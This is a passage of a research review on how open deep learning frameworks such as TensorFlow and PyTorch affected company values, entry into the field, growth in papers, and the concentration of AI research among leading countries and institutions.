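Rock's estimates of the gain in market value range from about $3 million to $14 billion. They are compatible, because they answer different questions.

| What Rock compared | Estimated gain in market value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more AI skills, all companies | $7.2–11.2 million | $2.7–4.4 million |
| 1% more AI skills, without the top fifth of AI users | $3.1–3.3 million | $1.6–1.7 million |
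| Any AI skills at launch (605 companies) | $1.6 billion per company | $0.75 billion |
| Deep learning skills at launch (60 companies) | $14.3 billion per company | $4.9 billion |

The figures in millions are for a 1 per cent increase in a company's AI skills. Rock's figure of $11 million is the highest of his estimates, which vary with what else he controls for, including other technical skills and the company's earlier value. When he drops the fifth of companies with the most AI skills, the estimate falls to about $3.3 million and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from the companies with the most AI skills, many of which are large.

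Rock estimated the figures in billions by comparing companies that had AI skills with companies that didn't, using a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. Among the companies without AI skills, the method gives more weight to those whose values had previously moved in parallel with the AI companies' values. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict what came later. This gives a better comparison than averaging all the companies without AI skills.

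The $14.3 billion is the gain per company with deep learning skills, not the total. Multiplying it by 60 gives about $860 billion, and multiplying $1.6 billion by 605 gives about $970 billion. These are very large sums to credit to one free software release. Large technology companies did well in 2016 and 2017 for many reasons, and Rock's weighting may not have removed the effects of all of them. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 60 companies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about $5 billion to $24 billion.

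Rock tested whether investors were simply bidding up technology companies in general by repeating the analysis for skills in data science, management, advertising, linear regression and A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product on real users). Only deep learning showed a clear jump at the time of the launch. He concedes that the jump could be noise, since few people listed deep learning as a skill before the launch, which makes the early estimates rough. Companies whose employees did work well suited to machine learning didn't gain either, so the increase apparently depended on having people who could build AI systems rather than having tasks those systems could do.

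### Higher values without higher productivity

Rock found no significant link between companies' AI skills and their productivity from 2014 to 2017, whether he measured output by revenue or by value added (roughly revenue minus the cost of materials). If TensorFlow had quickly made AI staff more productive, companies with more AI skills should have produced more from the same capital and labour.

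Rock argues that the companies became worth more because investors expected AI workers to become cheaper. A retailer that had spent years organising its sales records could make better use of them if it could hire people to train models on them, and after the launch such people looked likely to become plentiful. A competitor without such records gained less because it would have had to build them first.

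Rock reaches this explanation partly by ruling out others, and other expectations could have had the same effect. Investors might have concluded from Google's announcement that deep learning would be more profitable than they had thought, regardless of how many people could do it. Under either explanation, share prices could rise before any new workers had learned deep learning. The market-value results therefore reflect what investors expected. Although Rock had a comparison group for these results, they are weaker evidence than the LinkedIn counts that people entered the field.

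Rock's results show that cheaper skills can benefit companies that are already ahead. Knowledge of deep learning spread across many workers, but most of the gain in market value went to a small group of companies that had invested early. Pilz and colleagues described a similar pattern in computing, where falling costs give more people access and also let the leaders get more for their money. But a higher share price isn't a technical advance, and Rock didn't examine what these companies built.

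### How free tools help a newcomer

Rock's model treats the difficulty of learning as a single number, and interviews can show what contributes to that difficulty. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) draws on the same interviews with 23 practitioners that Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell summarised. It identifies three effects: standardisation, faster experiments and the creation of communities.

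Standardisation means that most people come to use the same tools and kinds of model. In 2016 a beginner had to choose between Theano, TensorFlow, Torch, Caffe2 and MXNet, any of which might soon be abandoned. By 2022 all 23 interviewees used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Learning one of these is less risky because many employers use it. In Rock's model, standardisation may therefore raise the expected reward of learning as well as lower its cost. Models also became standard parts. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell recall that a decade earlier it took considerable engineering to work with a network of one million weights, whereas by 2022 anyone with suitable hardware could download one with more than 170 billion. Someone who starts from a downloaded model can do useful work without training a network from scratch.

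Faster experiments help experts at least as much as beginners. For example, interviews described PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that summarises a model's weights and can save a researcher hours of debugging. A beginner who is stuck for a day may give up, so saving this time probably also helps people enter the field, but an expert who runs experiments every week will benefit far more often. The speedup for experts is the effect most relevant to the frontier, but it can't be measured from the interviews.

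Communities form around a framework because its users meet in public. They report faults, answer questions and write tutorials, and beginners can find all of this through a search engine. Each new group of users leaves more help for the next. Unlike the other two effects, standardised tools and faster experiments, this one depends on openness. A company could achieve those two with private software, but strangers couldn't publish fixes for it.

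The sample is the main weakness. Everyone interviewed had entered the field and was using one of the leading frameworks. The sample left out people who tried TensorFlow and gave up, and people who wanted to learn but lacked the hardware. A practitioner who calls PyTorch crucial might also have entered the field without it. Many would have learned Theano or paid for a commercial tool, and practitioners can't be expected to know what they would have done. The interviews with these 23 users are good evidence of how frameworks help, but they can't show how many people entered the field because of that help.

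In a master's thesis with the same title as the conference paper, Langenkamp (2022) estimated that each dollar invested in open machine learning software corresponds to at least $100 of economic value worldwide, or about $30 billion in 2022. This estimate doesn't show how many people entered the field either, because it includes time saved by experts as well as benefits to newcomers.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that writing a model in a framework was no longer a bottleneck by 2022. They expected attention to move to tools for data and large pretrained models. If they were right, the frameworks brought in most of their newcomers during the 2010s, and further improvements to PyTorch would have attracted relatively few.

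### Who helped to build the frameworks

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the OSS Communities of Deep Learning Frameworks*, counted everyone who had contributed to PyTorch or TensorFlow on GitHub up to August 2022. For PyTorch, 2,792 people had written code, and another 9,826 had taken part in discussions of faults and proposed changes without writing any. For TensorFlow, the figures were 3,288 and 19,750. Since 233 people had written code for both, the two frameworks had about 5,850 developers between them.

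TensorFlow's community grew steadily through its early releases and peaked at version 1.14 in 2019. It then shrank, and the number of people joining discussions reached its lowest point at version 2.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difficult move to TensorFlow 2 may explain the decline. PyTorch's community grew over the whole period, though unevenly. The number of people in its discussions nearly doubled between versions 0.4 and 1.0, fell sharply, and then recovered gradually.

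Because PyTorch grew, TensorFlow's decline after 2019 is much more likely to reflect people changing tools than fewer people taking up deep learning. The rate at which newcomers joined the core group of developers also fell in both projects, partly because everyone in a project's core group is new when it begins, so the rate can only fall from there.

Many people from outside Meta and Google contributed to PyTorch and TensorFlow, although Osborne and colleagues' counts show that the host companies wrote most of the code. Chen and colleagues write that Meta employs 64.4 per cent of PyTorch's developers and that Google employs 56.1 per cent of TensorFlow's, but these percentages appear to cover only people whose email addresses revealed an employer. The 595 developers with Meta addresses are 21 per cent of everyone who wrote code for PyTorch, and the 608 with Google addresses are 18 per cent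 of TensorFlow's developers. The true shares are probably in between, because employees can also contribute from private addresses.

Few of these outsiders were beginners. The researchers looked up the backgrounds of a sample of core developers and found that more than three quarters had worked on other open machine learning projects and over a fifth had doctorates. Improving a framework is harder than using one, so a count of contributors misses nearly everyone who only installed the software and trained a model. The count is therefore a poor guide to the size of the field, though it can show whether a community was active.

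### What happened when motion sensing became cheap

None of this evidence compares researchers who got a cheap tool with similar researchers who didn't. Studies of Microsoft's Kinect come closer. Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox 360 games console, launched in November 2010. Hackers soon released a free driver that let it work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers an inexpensive way to record movement in three dimensions. Previously, they had to write their own complicated programs to extract such data from cameras.

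Deep learning frameworks resemble Kinect in one way, as both automated a tedious technical task that had kept outsiders away. Kinect has an advantage as a natural experiment because Microsoft designed it for video games. A leading AI company launched TensorFlow during an AI boom, which makes it harder to separate the tool's effect from the boom's.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, followed computer scientists and electrical engineers before and after the launch. They separated those who had already published on motion sensing from those who hadn't, and measured how much each researcher published and how widely the topics ranged. They measured range with software that sorts papers into topics by the words they contain, instead of using official subject categories.

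Outsiders and specialists both published more and moved into more varied topics, and the effects were larger for the outsiders. One outsider who had worked on sound waves began to study seizures in infants, combining audio with video. Among the specialists, those who had focused most on motion sensing gained the most. Automation seems to have freed them to work on other problems rather than making their expertise worthless. One specialist adapted image-detection methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours.

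The outsiders also published more on projects unrelated to motion sensing. They may have found ideas and collaborators through Kinect that were useful elsewhere, or the researchers who took it up may already have been about to branch out. The surprise launch doesn't rule out the second explanation, because each researcher still chose whether to use the sensor.

If frameworks had the same effect as the Kinect, they would have both brought in outsiders and made specialists more productive, with a proportionally larger effect on outsiders. That would fit the idea that frameworks do more to spread deep learning than to advance its frontier, but not the stronger claim that they had no effect on the frontier. But a researcher with a Kinect and a computer had nearly everything the work required, while someone with TensorFlow still needed data and processors. Frameworks should therefore have increased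 entry into the cheaper kinds of deep learning more than entry into work on the largest models. The Kinect researchers had also published before, so the study shows established researchers changing direction and can't show whether cheap tools attract students who would otherwise have left research.

Outsiders didn't always master the new tool. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis (2017) used the same event to study who worked with whom. After the cost fell, teams needed motion-sensing specialists less, and experts from other areas entered the field by working with generalists, whose knowledge spanned several fields. Similarly, a medical researcher could appear on a deep learning paper because a colleague knew PyTorch, so the number of people publishing in the field can grow faster than the number who can train a network.

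## How much of the growth in papers is due to the frameworks?

Nobody has measured how much of the growth in AI papers came from open frameworks. TensorFlow alone probably accounts for a small part, because deep learning was already spreading and researchers had other free tools when Google released TensorFlow. Open frameworks as a whole may account for much more, since Theano and Torch were free before the rapid growth began.

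### How fast the literature grew

The size of the increase depends heavily on what one counts. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), part of Stanford University's yearly statistical survey, shows that the yearly number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2019. That period starts eight years before work on Theano began. AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers rose from 0.82 to 3.8 per cent, a factor of 4.6, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from growth in publishing across all fields.

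Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AI papers within computer science. The number of these papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, but grew by only 6.3 per cent in the final year. The table shows this count alongside three from the 2021 edition.

| What the count covers | Period | Growth over the period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers | 2000–2019 | nearly 12-fold | 14% |
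| AI conference papers | 2010–2019 | 1.09-fold | 1% |
| AI papers on arXiv, a site for preprints | 2015–2020 | 6.3-fold | 45% |
| AI papers in computer science | 2013–2024 | 2.5-fold | 9% |

The number of AI papers on arXiv grew rapidly after TensorFlow's release, while the number at conferences barely changed. The counts use different databases and definitions. The arXiv figure also rose because computer scientists increasingly posted papers online without waiting for a journal.

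All four counts cover AI in general. The best source for neural networks is Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), *Artificial intelligence in science*. They used software to find phrases that appear in the same contexts as "neural network", then searched a large database of journals and proceedings for the 30 most frequent and found 260,459 publications from 1990 to 2018. Many are older than Theano. Between 2000 and 2009, researchers in China contributed to about 20,000 and researchers in the United States to about 14,000. The number of publications grew by about 10 per cent a year around 2005. Growth slowed around 2010, then recovered and reached 20 per cent a year by 2018.

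Neural networks were still rare in most sciences in 2018. They featured in 2.6 per cent of papers in technology (which includes computer science), 1.02 per cent in the physical sciences and 0.3 per cent in the life sciences. But the share was rising fastest in the life sciences, where it was lowest. It rose by 47 per cent in a year there, compared with 18 per cent in technology.

The search also picks up the small networks of the 1990s, which could be built without a framework. A preprint of the study, *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), used the same search phrases but called the results "deep learning" papers. The published label is more accurate, since "neural network" appears about 17 times as often in the results as "deep learning". The early part of the study's curve is therefore a poor guide to the growth of deep learning. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, looked at deep learning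 separately in arXiv data and found that its share of papers had quadrupled since 2012.

Paper counts also exclude most of what people do with frameworks. Stanford HAI reports 1,549 AI projects on GitHub in 2011 and about 5.6 million in 2025. Only 207,000 of the 2025 projects have ten or more stars, and many of the rest are personal experiments. This fits with free tools letting many more people do what others already could, but it is weak evidence about new research.

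### Did growth speed up after each release?

The number of deep learning papers began to grow before TensorFlow's release in November 2015, so TensorFlow did not start the growth. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) identified 4,656 papers in the natural sciences that used deep learning. The first dates from 2009, and the yearly number has grown consistently since 2012. A 2025 European Commission study, summarised in the French scientific information bulletin LaLIST, also dates the surge of AI in nearly all areas of research to the early 2010s.

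In 2012, a deep neural network won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to try deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, one of the network's designers, wrote its GPU code himself, so the result didn't depend on any of the general frameworks.

The growth rates that Bianchini and colleagues report had also begun to recover before TensorFlow was released. If the rate rose evenly from 2010 to 2018, more than three fifths of the rise had happened by the end of 2015. There could still be a modest jump after the release that their figures don't show, because the figures are three-year averages, which would spread a sudden change in 2016 across several points on the curve. The months it takes to write and publish a paper would blur the jump further.

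The timing is evidence against TensorFlow as the main cause, but not against open frameworks in general. Researchers could use Theano and Torch throughout the upturn, and Caffe from 2014. Growth did not jump when Theano appeared, and it slowed soon after, around 2010. We would expect a slow acceleration from tools that improved and gained users gradually, but we would also expect one from cheaper chips.

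### Papers that name a framework

Counts of the papers that mention each framework mostly measure people switching tools, so they are a poor test of how much growth the frameworks caused. *Deep Learning in Mining Biological Data* (2020) reports a search of about 2,000 arXiv papers from March 2017, in which TensorFlow came first, followed by PyTorch, Caffe, Keras, Torch and Theano. PyTorch ranked second about two months after its release, while Theano, the pioneer, was already sixth.

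Two years later, in the first half of 2019, about 1,800 arXiv papers mentioned TensorFlow and about the same number mentioned PyTorch, according to figures that Lorica charted from RISELab, a computing laboratory at Berkeley. For PyTorch, this was an increase of 194 per cent in a year, from roughly 610 papers. If mentions of PyTorch had grown only as fast as AI papers on arXiv, which increased by 45 per cent in an average year, they would have reached about 890. So about three quarters of the increase came from something other than the growth of the field, most likely from people leaving other frameworks.

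For another measure, Paszke and colleagues took the arXiv papers that mentioned any of eight frameworks each month and calculated what percentage mentioned PyTorch. This percentage doesn't measure growth in the number of papers, so it could rise even if the total number of deep learning papers were falling. Their list of frameworks is more useful here because it shows how many substitutes existed: besides PyTorch and TensorFlow, it includes Caffe, Chainer, CNTK, Keras, MXNet and Theano.

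### Other causes of the growth

Stanford HAI reports that by 2024 a given amount of GPU computation cost about one five-hundredth of what it had in 2006. This drop in price removed an obstacle to using deep networks. According to *Deep Learning in Science*, the deep networks of the 1980s and 1990s needed too much computation for practical use, and many researchers turned to kernel machines, a family of methods that gave similar results in various applications with much less computation.

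Training methods also improved. In a network with many layers, the corrections computed during training tended to fade before they reached the earliest layers, so those layers hardly learned. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues avoided this by training one layer at a time. Work on Theano began two years later in Montréal, where Yoshua Bengio, another leader of the revival, had his laboratory. Frameworks contributed to progress in deep learning, but earlier progress had also helped create the demand for them.

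Large datasets and striking results probably also contributed to the growth. The paper on the 2012 ImageNet winner is the most cited of the influential works that Bianchini and colleagues list, with 7,177 citations from their sample. They also found that the most cited works shifted over time from theory to methods that performed well on images and text, which suggests that results drew people in. More recently, generative AI was the subject of about 34,000 papers in 2024, and the number was still growing sharply. PyTorch made many of those papers easier to write, but it had already been the leading research framework for years, so it can't explain their timing.

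Company spending influences the AI frontier much more directly than it influences the number of papers. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI. But universities accounted for 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024 and companies for 11 per cent. Company spending also affects the number of papers indirectly, through the jobs that attract students and through the frameworks themselves.

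Researchers also began to share more of their code. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the proportion of papers with public code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. Researchers who want to extend a published method save more time by downloading working code than by rebuilding the method in a good framework. But sharing code is easier when most people use the same framework, so some of this effect is due to the frameworks.

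When causes multiply each other's effects, the growth they produce can't be divided among them in percentages. Suppose the number of papers equals software quality times computing power times the number of interested researchers, and each of the three doubles from 1 to 2. The number of papers rises from 1 to 8. Without better software it would have reached only 4, so one could credit better software with 4 of the 7 additional papers, or 57 per cent. The same reasoning gives 57 per cent for computing power and 57 per cent for researchers, for a total of 171 per cent.

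Economists often use formulas that multiply inputs in this way, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed one for AI whose inputs include computing power, talent and data. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell note that it omits open-source software. They also object that it treats its inputs as independent when, for example, a large pretrained model depends on both the framework and the chips. A better question is how many papers researchers would have written in a specific world without the frameworks, and the answer varies greatly depending on which world one imagines.

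### A world without TensorFlow

The figures of Bianchini and colleagues allow a rough, generous estimate of how many neural-network papers would have been lost if Google had kept TensorFlow private and nothing else had changed. The estimate assumes that the number of neural-network papers grew by 20 per cent in each of 2016, 2017 and 2018, that it would have grown at the 2005 rate of 10 per cent without a new framework, and that TensorFlow and PyTorch caused the whole difference.

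| World | Growth in 2016, 2017 and 2018 | Papers in 2018 (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook both release their frameworks | 20%, 20%, 20% | 173 |
| No TensorFlow, but PyTorch arrives in January 2017 | 10%, 20%, 20% | 158 |
| Neither framework | 10%, 10%, 10% | 133 |

Researchers would have published about 8 per cent fewer neural-network papers in 2018 without TensorFlow, and 23 per cent fewer without either framework. Both figures are probably too high, because they include all the growth that came from cheaper chips, better methods and famous results in those years. They could be too low if interest would have faded without the frameworks, as it did around 2010.

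The middle row assumes that Facebook would have released PyTorch on the same date. Facebook had its own reasons to release it, and PyTorch's predecessor Torch was already in use, but competition with Google may have sped up the release. If PyTorch had come later, more people would have had to use the older tools. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* describes these as hard to learn, citing Theano's graphs and the Lua language that Torch7 required. Experts would have managed, so the delay would mainly have affected the newcomers behind the growth in skills that Rock saw on LinkedIn after the launch, many of whom were not writing papers anyway.

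### A world without any open framework

The loss would have been much larger if companies had kept all their frameworks internal and universities had published none. Google would still have had DistBelief and its successor, and other big laboratories would have built equivalents. Outsiders would have gone back to deriving formulas by hand, writing their own GPU code or paying for commercial software.

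Without open-source frameworks, researchers would still have published some neural-network papers, as they had published tens of thousands before Theano. But the networks in those earlier papers were mostly small. As models grew to dozens of layers, building one from scratch would have taken more work, and researchers with internal tools would have had a growing advantage over those without.

Without the frameworks, scientists outside computer science would probably have lost the most. In the early 1990s, about 70 per cent of neural-network papers in the life sciences appeared in journals or proceedings that also counted as computer science. By 2018 only about 20 per cent did, as biologists and doctors had taken up the method themselves. The frameworks can't explain all of this decline, which began long before Theano. But biologists have less time than computer scientists to write GPU code,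 so growth outside computer science should depend more on easy tools.

Much of that work applied a known method to new data. In the health sciences, Bianchini and colleagues compared papers that used neural networks with other papers in the same journals, in a sample of about 1.1 million papers. The neural-network papers were less likely to cite combinations of journals that had never been cited together before. This is only a correlation, and a paper can be original in other ways, but it suggests that the absence of open frameworks would have slowed the spread of known methods more than it slowed frontier research.

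Without open frameworks, the later tools built on them would have been lost as well. Osborne and colleagues describe Transformers, a Hugging Face library for downloading and adapting pretrained models, which works on top of TensorFlow and PyTorch. A library like it would have needed its own framework, and people who never write a network from scratch would also have lost their way of using deep learning. The total effect of open frameworks may therefore be far larger than the sum of the effects of individual releases. If one framework were removed, its users would switch to another, but removing all of them would also remove the tools that depend on them.

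If companies had not released their frameworks, researchers would probably still have had free ones, though slower and clumsier, because academics kept writing free tools whether or not a company wanted them. Travis Oliphant created the array library NumPy against the wishes of his advisers and peers at Brigham Young University, and regarded it as a public service. Google and Facebook could have withheld their own frameworks, but they couldn't have stopped people at universities from improving Theano and Torch. Researchers would probably have written fewer papers than they did with the corporate frameworks, but more than they would have with no free frameworks at all.

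### Steering research towards deep learning

Frameworks may also have drawn researchers to deep learning from other kinds of AI, in which case some deep learning papers replaced other AI papers instead of adding to the total. PyTorch is much better supported than the leading tool for automated planning, and employers advertise far more jobs in deep learning than in planning or probabilistic programming. From this and the interviews, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell conclude that ease of use affects which problems researchers choose, and that popular tools have encouraged more work on deep learning than its scientific merit justifies.

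The job counts are weak evidence for this, since companies would also advertise for many deep learning engineers if the method simply worked better. The difference in support is more persuasive, because a student choosing a thesis topic will notice it long before learning which method is better.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who both worked on TensorFlow, make a related criticism in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They argue that software engineers were getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. AI chips are fastest on a few large operations, so engineers write highly tuned routines for those operations, and frameworks encourage people to build models out of them. A researcher whose idea needs a different operation gets a slow program and may give up. A 2019 blog summary with the same title gives a small example. Referring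 to an array's dimensions by name instead of by number would be convenient, but too many parts of the system rely on the numbers.

Frameworks may affect the variety of research within deep learning as well as its competition with other approaches, and some measurements support this. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) ran about 65 functions from each of the three leading frameworks on both GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips. On TPUs, 44 per cent of the PyTorch functions failed at least partly, compared with about 3 per cent for JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind. Of the PyTorch functions that they could time on both chips, 81 per cent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU.

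Those are large penalties for leaving the usual combination of software and chip. But popular functions failed about as often as obscure ones, so the failures didn't particularly affect unusual ideas. The tests were also very short, and the penalties might be smaller in a long training run. Mince and colleagues measured an obstacle to experimentation, but nobody knows how many projects researchers abandoned because of it.

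Deep learning may have grown because of its results rather than its frameworks. Researchers gave up neural networks in the 1990s, when kernel machines did similar work with fewer resources, and returned when neural networks performed better. The decisive demonstration in 2012 ran on custom code, before any large company had released a framework. This order of events suggests that good tools did not create deep learning's lead.

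The frameworks could still have increased the growth in papers. After 2015, deep learning had full-time engineering teams at two of the world's richest companies, and automated planning had nothing comparable. Part of this advantage may come from the method itself. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell observe that programmers first standardise tasks that are tedious, detailed and much the same every time. Computing derivatives fits that description, so one tool can serve almost every neural network. If planning problems have less in common, the same spending on planning tools would have helped researchers less.

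Frameworks could have harmed safety by drawing talented people away from methods that come with proofs, and a count of deep learning papers would not show this. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of flight software, for which engineers use theorem provers, programs closely linked to automated planning that can show that code is free of certain faults. Deep learning offered no such guarantee when they wrote in 2022. But if deep learning would have become dominant anyway, safety researchers at least gained good tools for studying the systems that companies were going to build.

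### The missing study

No known study isolates the effect of a framework's release on the number of papers. The closest is *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025), a difference-in-differences study of deep learning as a whole. It covers 318,061 papers from AI conferences and compares those labelled as neural-network research with the rest, before and after 2012. Relative to other papers, neural-network papers increased by 42 per cent in computer vision and 35 per cent in language processing, but by only 4 to 6 per cent in the other four fields.

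The method requires the two groups to have followed parallel trends beforehand, and in most of the fields they hadn't. The period after 2012 runs to 2017, so it includes the ImageNet result, cheaper GPUs and the releases of Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch. A researcher who switches from another method to neural networks also adds a paper to one group and removes one from the other, so a change of topic looks like a large increase in output.

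A better design would follow researchers instead of topics, and could make use of the delay before TensorFlow supported R. One could take everyone who had published machine learning papers with public code before November 2015, sort them by whether they wrote in Python or R, and count their neural-network papers every year from 2012. Preprints would be better than conference papers for this, because conferences accept a limited number. The effect would be

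(ln P₂ − ln P₁) − (ln R₂ − ln R₁)

where P and R are the yearly papers of the Python and R users, 1 and 2 stand for before and after the release, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns percentage growth into differences. If Python users went from 100 papers to 180 and R users from 100 to 150, the result would be 0.18, or 20 per cent more papers because of TensorFlow.

Three checks would test whether that number is credible. The two groups should have grown at the same rate before the release. A made-up release date, such as November 2013, should produce no effect. The R users should catch up once they get TensorFlow. Even if the number passed these checks, R users who learned Python before then would make the estimate too low.

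Python users already had Theano, so this design could measure only what TensorFlow added to the existing free tools. To estimate the effect of having any framework at all, a study would have to follow researchers whose methods no framework supported, before and after one added support. Developers tend to add features that many users are asking for, and that existing demand would make a new feature look more effective than it was. The best cases would be features added for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a chip maker updating its library.

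Counting safety papers separately in the same data would show whether safety research responds more or less strongly to better tools than capability research does. Counting papers that set a new benchmark record would help to separate frontier advances from diffusion. The main obstacle is that few people worked on safety in 2015 under the narrow definition. A study of TensorFlow's release would therefore need a broad definition to find any effect, and a later event, such as the release of an interpretability tool, might be a better subject.

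## Which countries and institutions gained?

Researchers in many countries gained from open frameworks, but the most prominent research and the strongest models still come mostly from a few countries, large companies and elite universities. Two studies trace how deep learning became concentrated while the frameworks were free. Neither separates the effect of the frameworks from the effects of cheaper chips or company spending, so they show who gained from deep learning but not how much the frameworks contributed.

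### New places, then consolidation

Economists who study new industries often find that newcomers have a good chance and activity is spread out while nobody knows which design will win. Once a standard design emerges, scale matters more and activity gathers in fewer places. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, looked for this pattern in deep learning. They used a second database to match about 134,000 computer science papers from arXiv to their authors' institutions, then mapped where each institution was. They identified about 15,000 of the papers as deep learning research, using software that detects words that tend to appear together.

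They measured how far each place specialised in deep learning with an index:

specialisation = (deep learning's share of the place's papers) ÷ (deep learning's share of all papers)

If deep learning makes up 20 per cent of a country's papers and 10 per cent of the world's, the country scores 2. Concentration is measured by the ten leading countries' share of papers with more citations than the median for their year.

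That share and the share of the 30 leading regions both fell suddenly around 2012 and then rose again. From 2009 to 2017, deep learning was always more concentrated than computer science as a whole. The dip came after Theano's release but three years before TensorFlow's, and concentration then increased while TensorFlow and PyTorch were spreading. Easier tools evidently didn't stop research from gathering in the leading centres, though it might have gathered there faster without these tools. The dip may have little to do with deep learning, because it also appears in the rest of the arXiv papers. Researchers in more places may simply have started posting their work on arXiv.

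Deep learning grew from 3 per cent of these papers before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards, so a country outside the top ten could publish several times as many deep learning papers as before while its share of them shrank. That would still be diffusion, even as the leaders pulled further ahead.

The United States produced about a third of deep learning papers, about the same as its share of other computer science papers. China's share of deep learning papers was more than double its share of other computer science papers, which made it the most specialised of the large countries. Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the United States became more specialised after 2012, while most European countries became less so. But China's specialisation had barely changed since before 2012, so TensorFlow and PyTorch can't have created it. Bianchini and colleagues' counts support this, since they show China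 already ahead of the United States in neural-network papers in the 2000s.

Klinger and colleagues also used data on 451 regions to study why some did better than others. Regions that had both related research and related companies before 2012 tended to specialise in deep learning later, whereas related research alone made no clear difference. Free access to a framework doesn't give students in other regions the jobs and experienced colleagues that such companies provide. But the model explains only about 17 per cent of the variation between regions, and local funding or policy could account for part of the link.

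### Large companies and elite universities

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studies institutions instead of places. It uses 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. The paper treats the 2012 ImageNet result as a surprise that changed the AI conferences but had little effect on the others.

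The two groups might already have been on different paths, so Ahmed and Wahed used the generalised synthetic control method, which predicts how many papers a group of institutions would have published at AI conference i in year t without the surprise:

predicted papers = βx + α_i + η_t + λ_i f_t

Here x is the conference's total number of papers, α_i is the group's usual level at that conference, and η_t is whatever affects every conference that year. The last term covers trends, f_t, that affect some conferences more than others, and λ_i measures how strongly conference i follows them. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the prediction, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012.

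| Group | Average papers per conference per year | Difference from prediction after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | 0 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 |

The averages cover all 57 conferences, and AI conferences are often much larger. The companies' gain grew over time, reaching about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Most of the growth in company papers came from work with universities, usually elite ones. Companies of all kinds published 26 more papers per conference per year with top-50 universities, but only 4 more with those ranked 301–500.

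Two checks support the method, since neither a made-up surprise date in 2009 nor a test on software engineering conferences showed a clear effect. The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. In the main results, a paper by authors at Google and Stanford counts fully for both groups. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit among authors, the companies' gain halved to 22 papers, and universities ranked 51–200 also fell below their predictions. With a different university ranking, the elite universities' gain was 19 papers instead of 40.

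The losses also arise partly because the model holds the size of each conference fixed, so when one group publishes more than predicted, others must generally publish less. Lower-ranked universities may well have published more AI papers than before, but fewer than if they had kept their share of a growing field. The study also leaves out less selective venues, where a newcomer who applies PyTorch to photographs of crops is most likely to publish. It is therefore better evidence of who took part in leading research than of who learned to use deep learning.

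### How free software and concentration can coexist

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide to computing power. They treat research output as the product of knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort, and argue that expensive equipment favours those who can pay for it. Cheap tools can help researchers with fewer resources. An earlier study they cite found that Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, helped researchers at middle-ranked universities more than those at elite ones because it made working with distant colleagues cheaper.

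In deep learning, the cost of software fell, as costs had with Bitnet, while the computing required for leading work rose steeply. To illustrate with invented costs, suppose a framework saves $45,000 of programming on any project.

| Project | Programming | Computing | Total | Saving from the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without a framework | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | |
| Standard, with a framework | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 82% |
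| Leading, without a framework | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | |
| Leading, with a framework | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 | 18% |

With the framework, a laboratory with $20,000 can afford two standard projects instead of none, but it still cannot afford a leading one. If the computing for a leading project rises to $2 million, the framework saves only 2 per cent of the project's cost. The number of laboratories doing deep learning can therefore grow while the number at the frontier shrinks. The example probably understates how much frameworks help the leaders, because spreading a model over thousands of chips also takes a lot of programming, and skilled researchers' time is scarce even at rich companies.

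By 2020, training an AI system could be very expensive. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, cost $35 million. Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had a yearly budget of $90 million at the time.

The study's direct evidence that computing caused the divide is weaker. Company papers increased more in years when the best-known models used more computing. But the study used a single worldwide computing figure for each year, so anything else that grew after 2012, including salaries and the use of frameworks, would fit equally well. The study also compared the words in papers from two AI conferences, with similar results for both. Companies and elite universities wrote more about GPUs, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods that need less computing. This fits the study's explanation,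 but staff could matter as much as computing. Companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and a university that lost its deep learning specialist would also have gone back to older methods.

### Who leads now

The latest figures from Stanford HAI show how much the answer depends on whether one counts papers, software or models.

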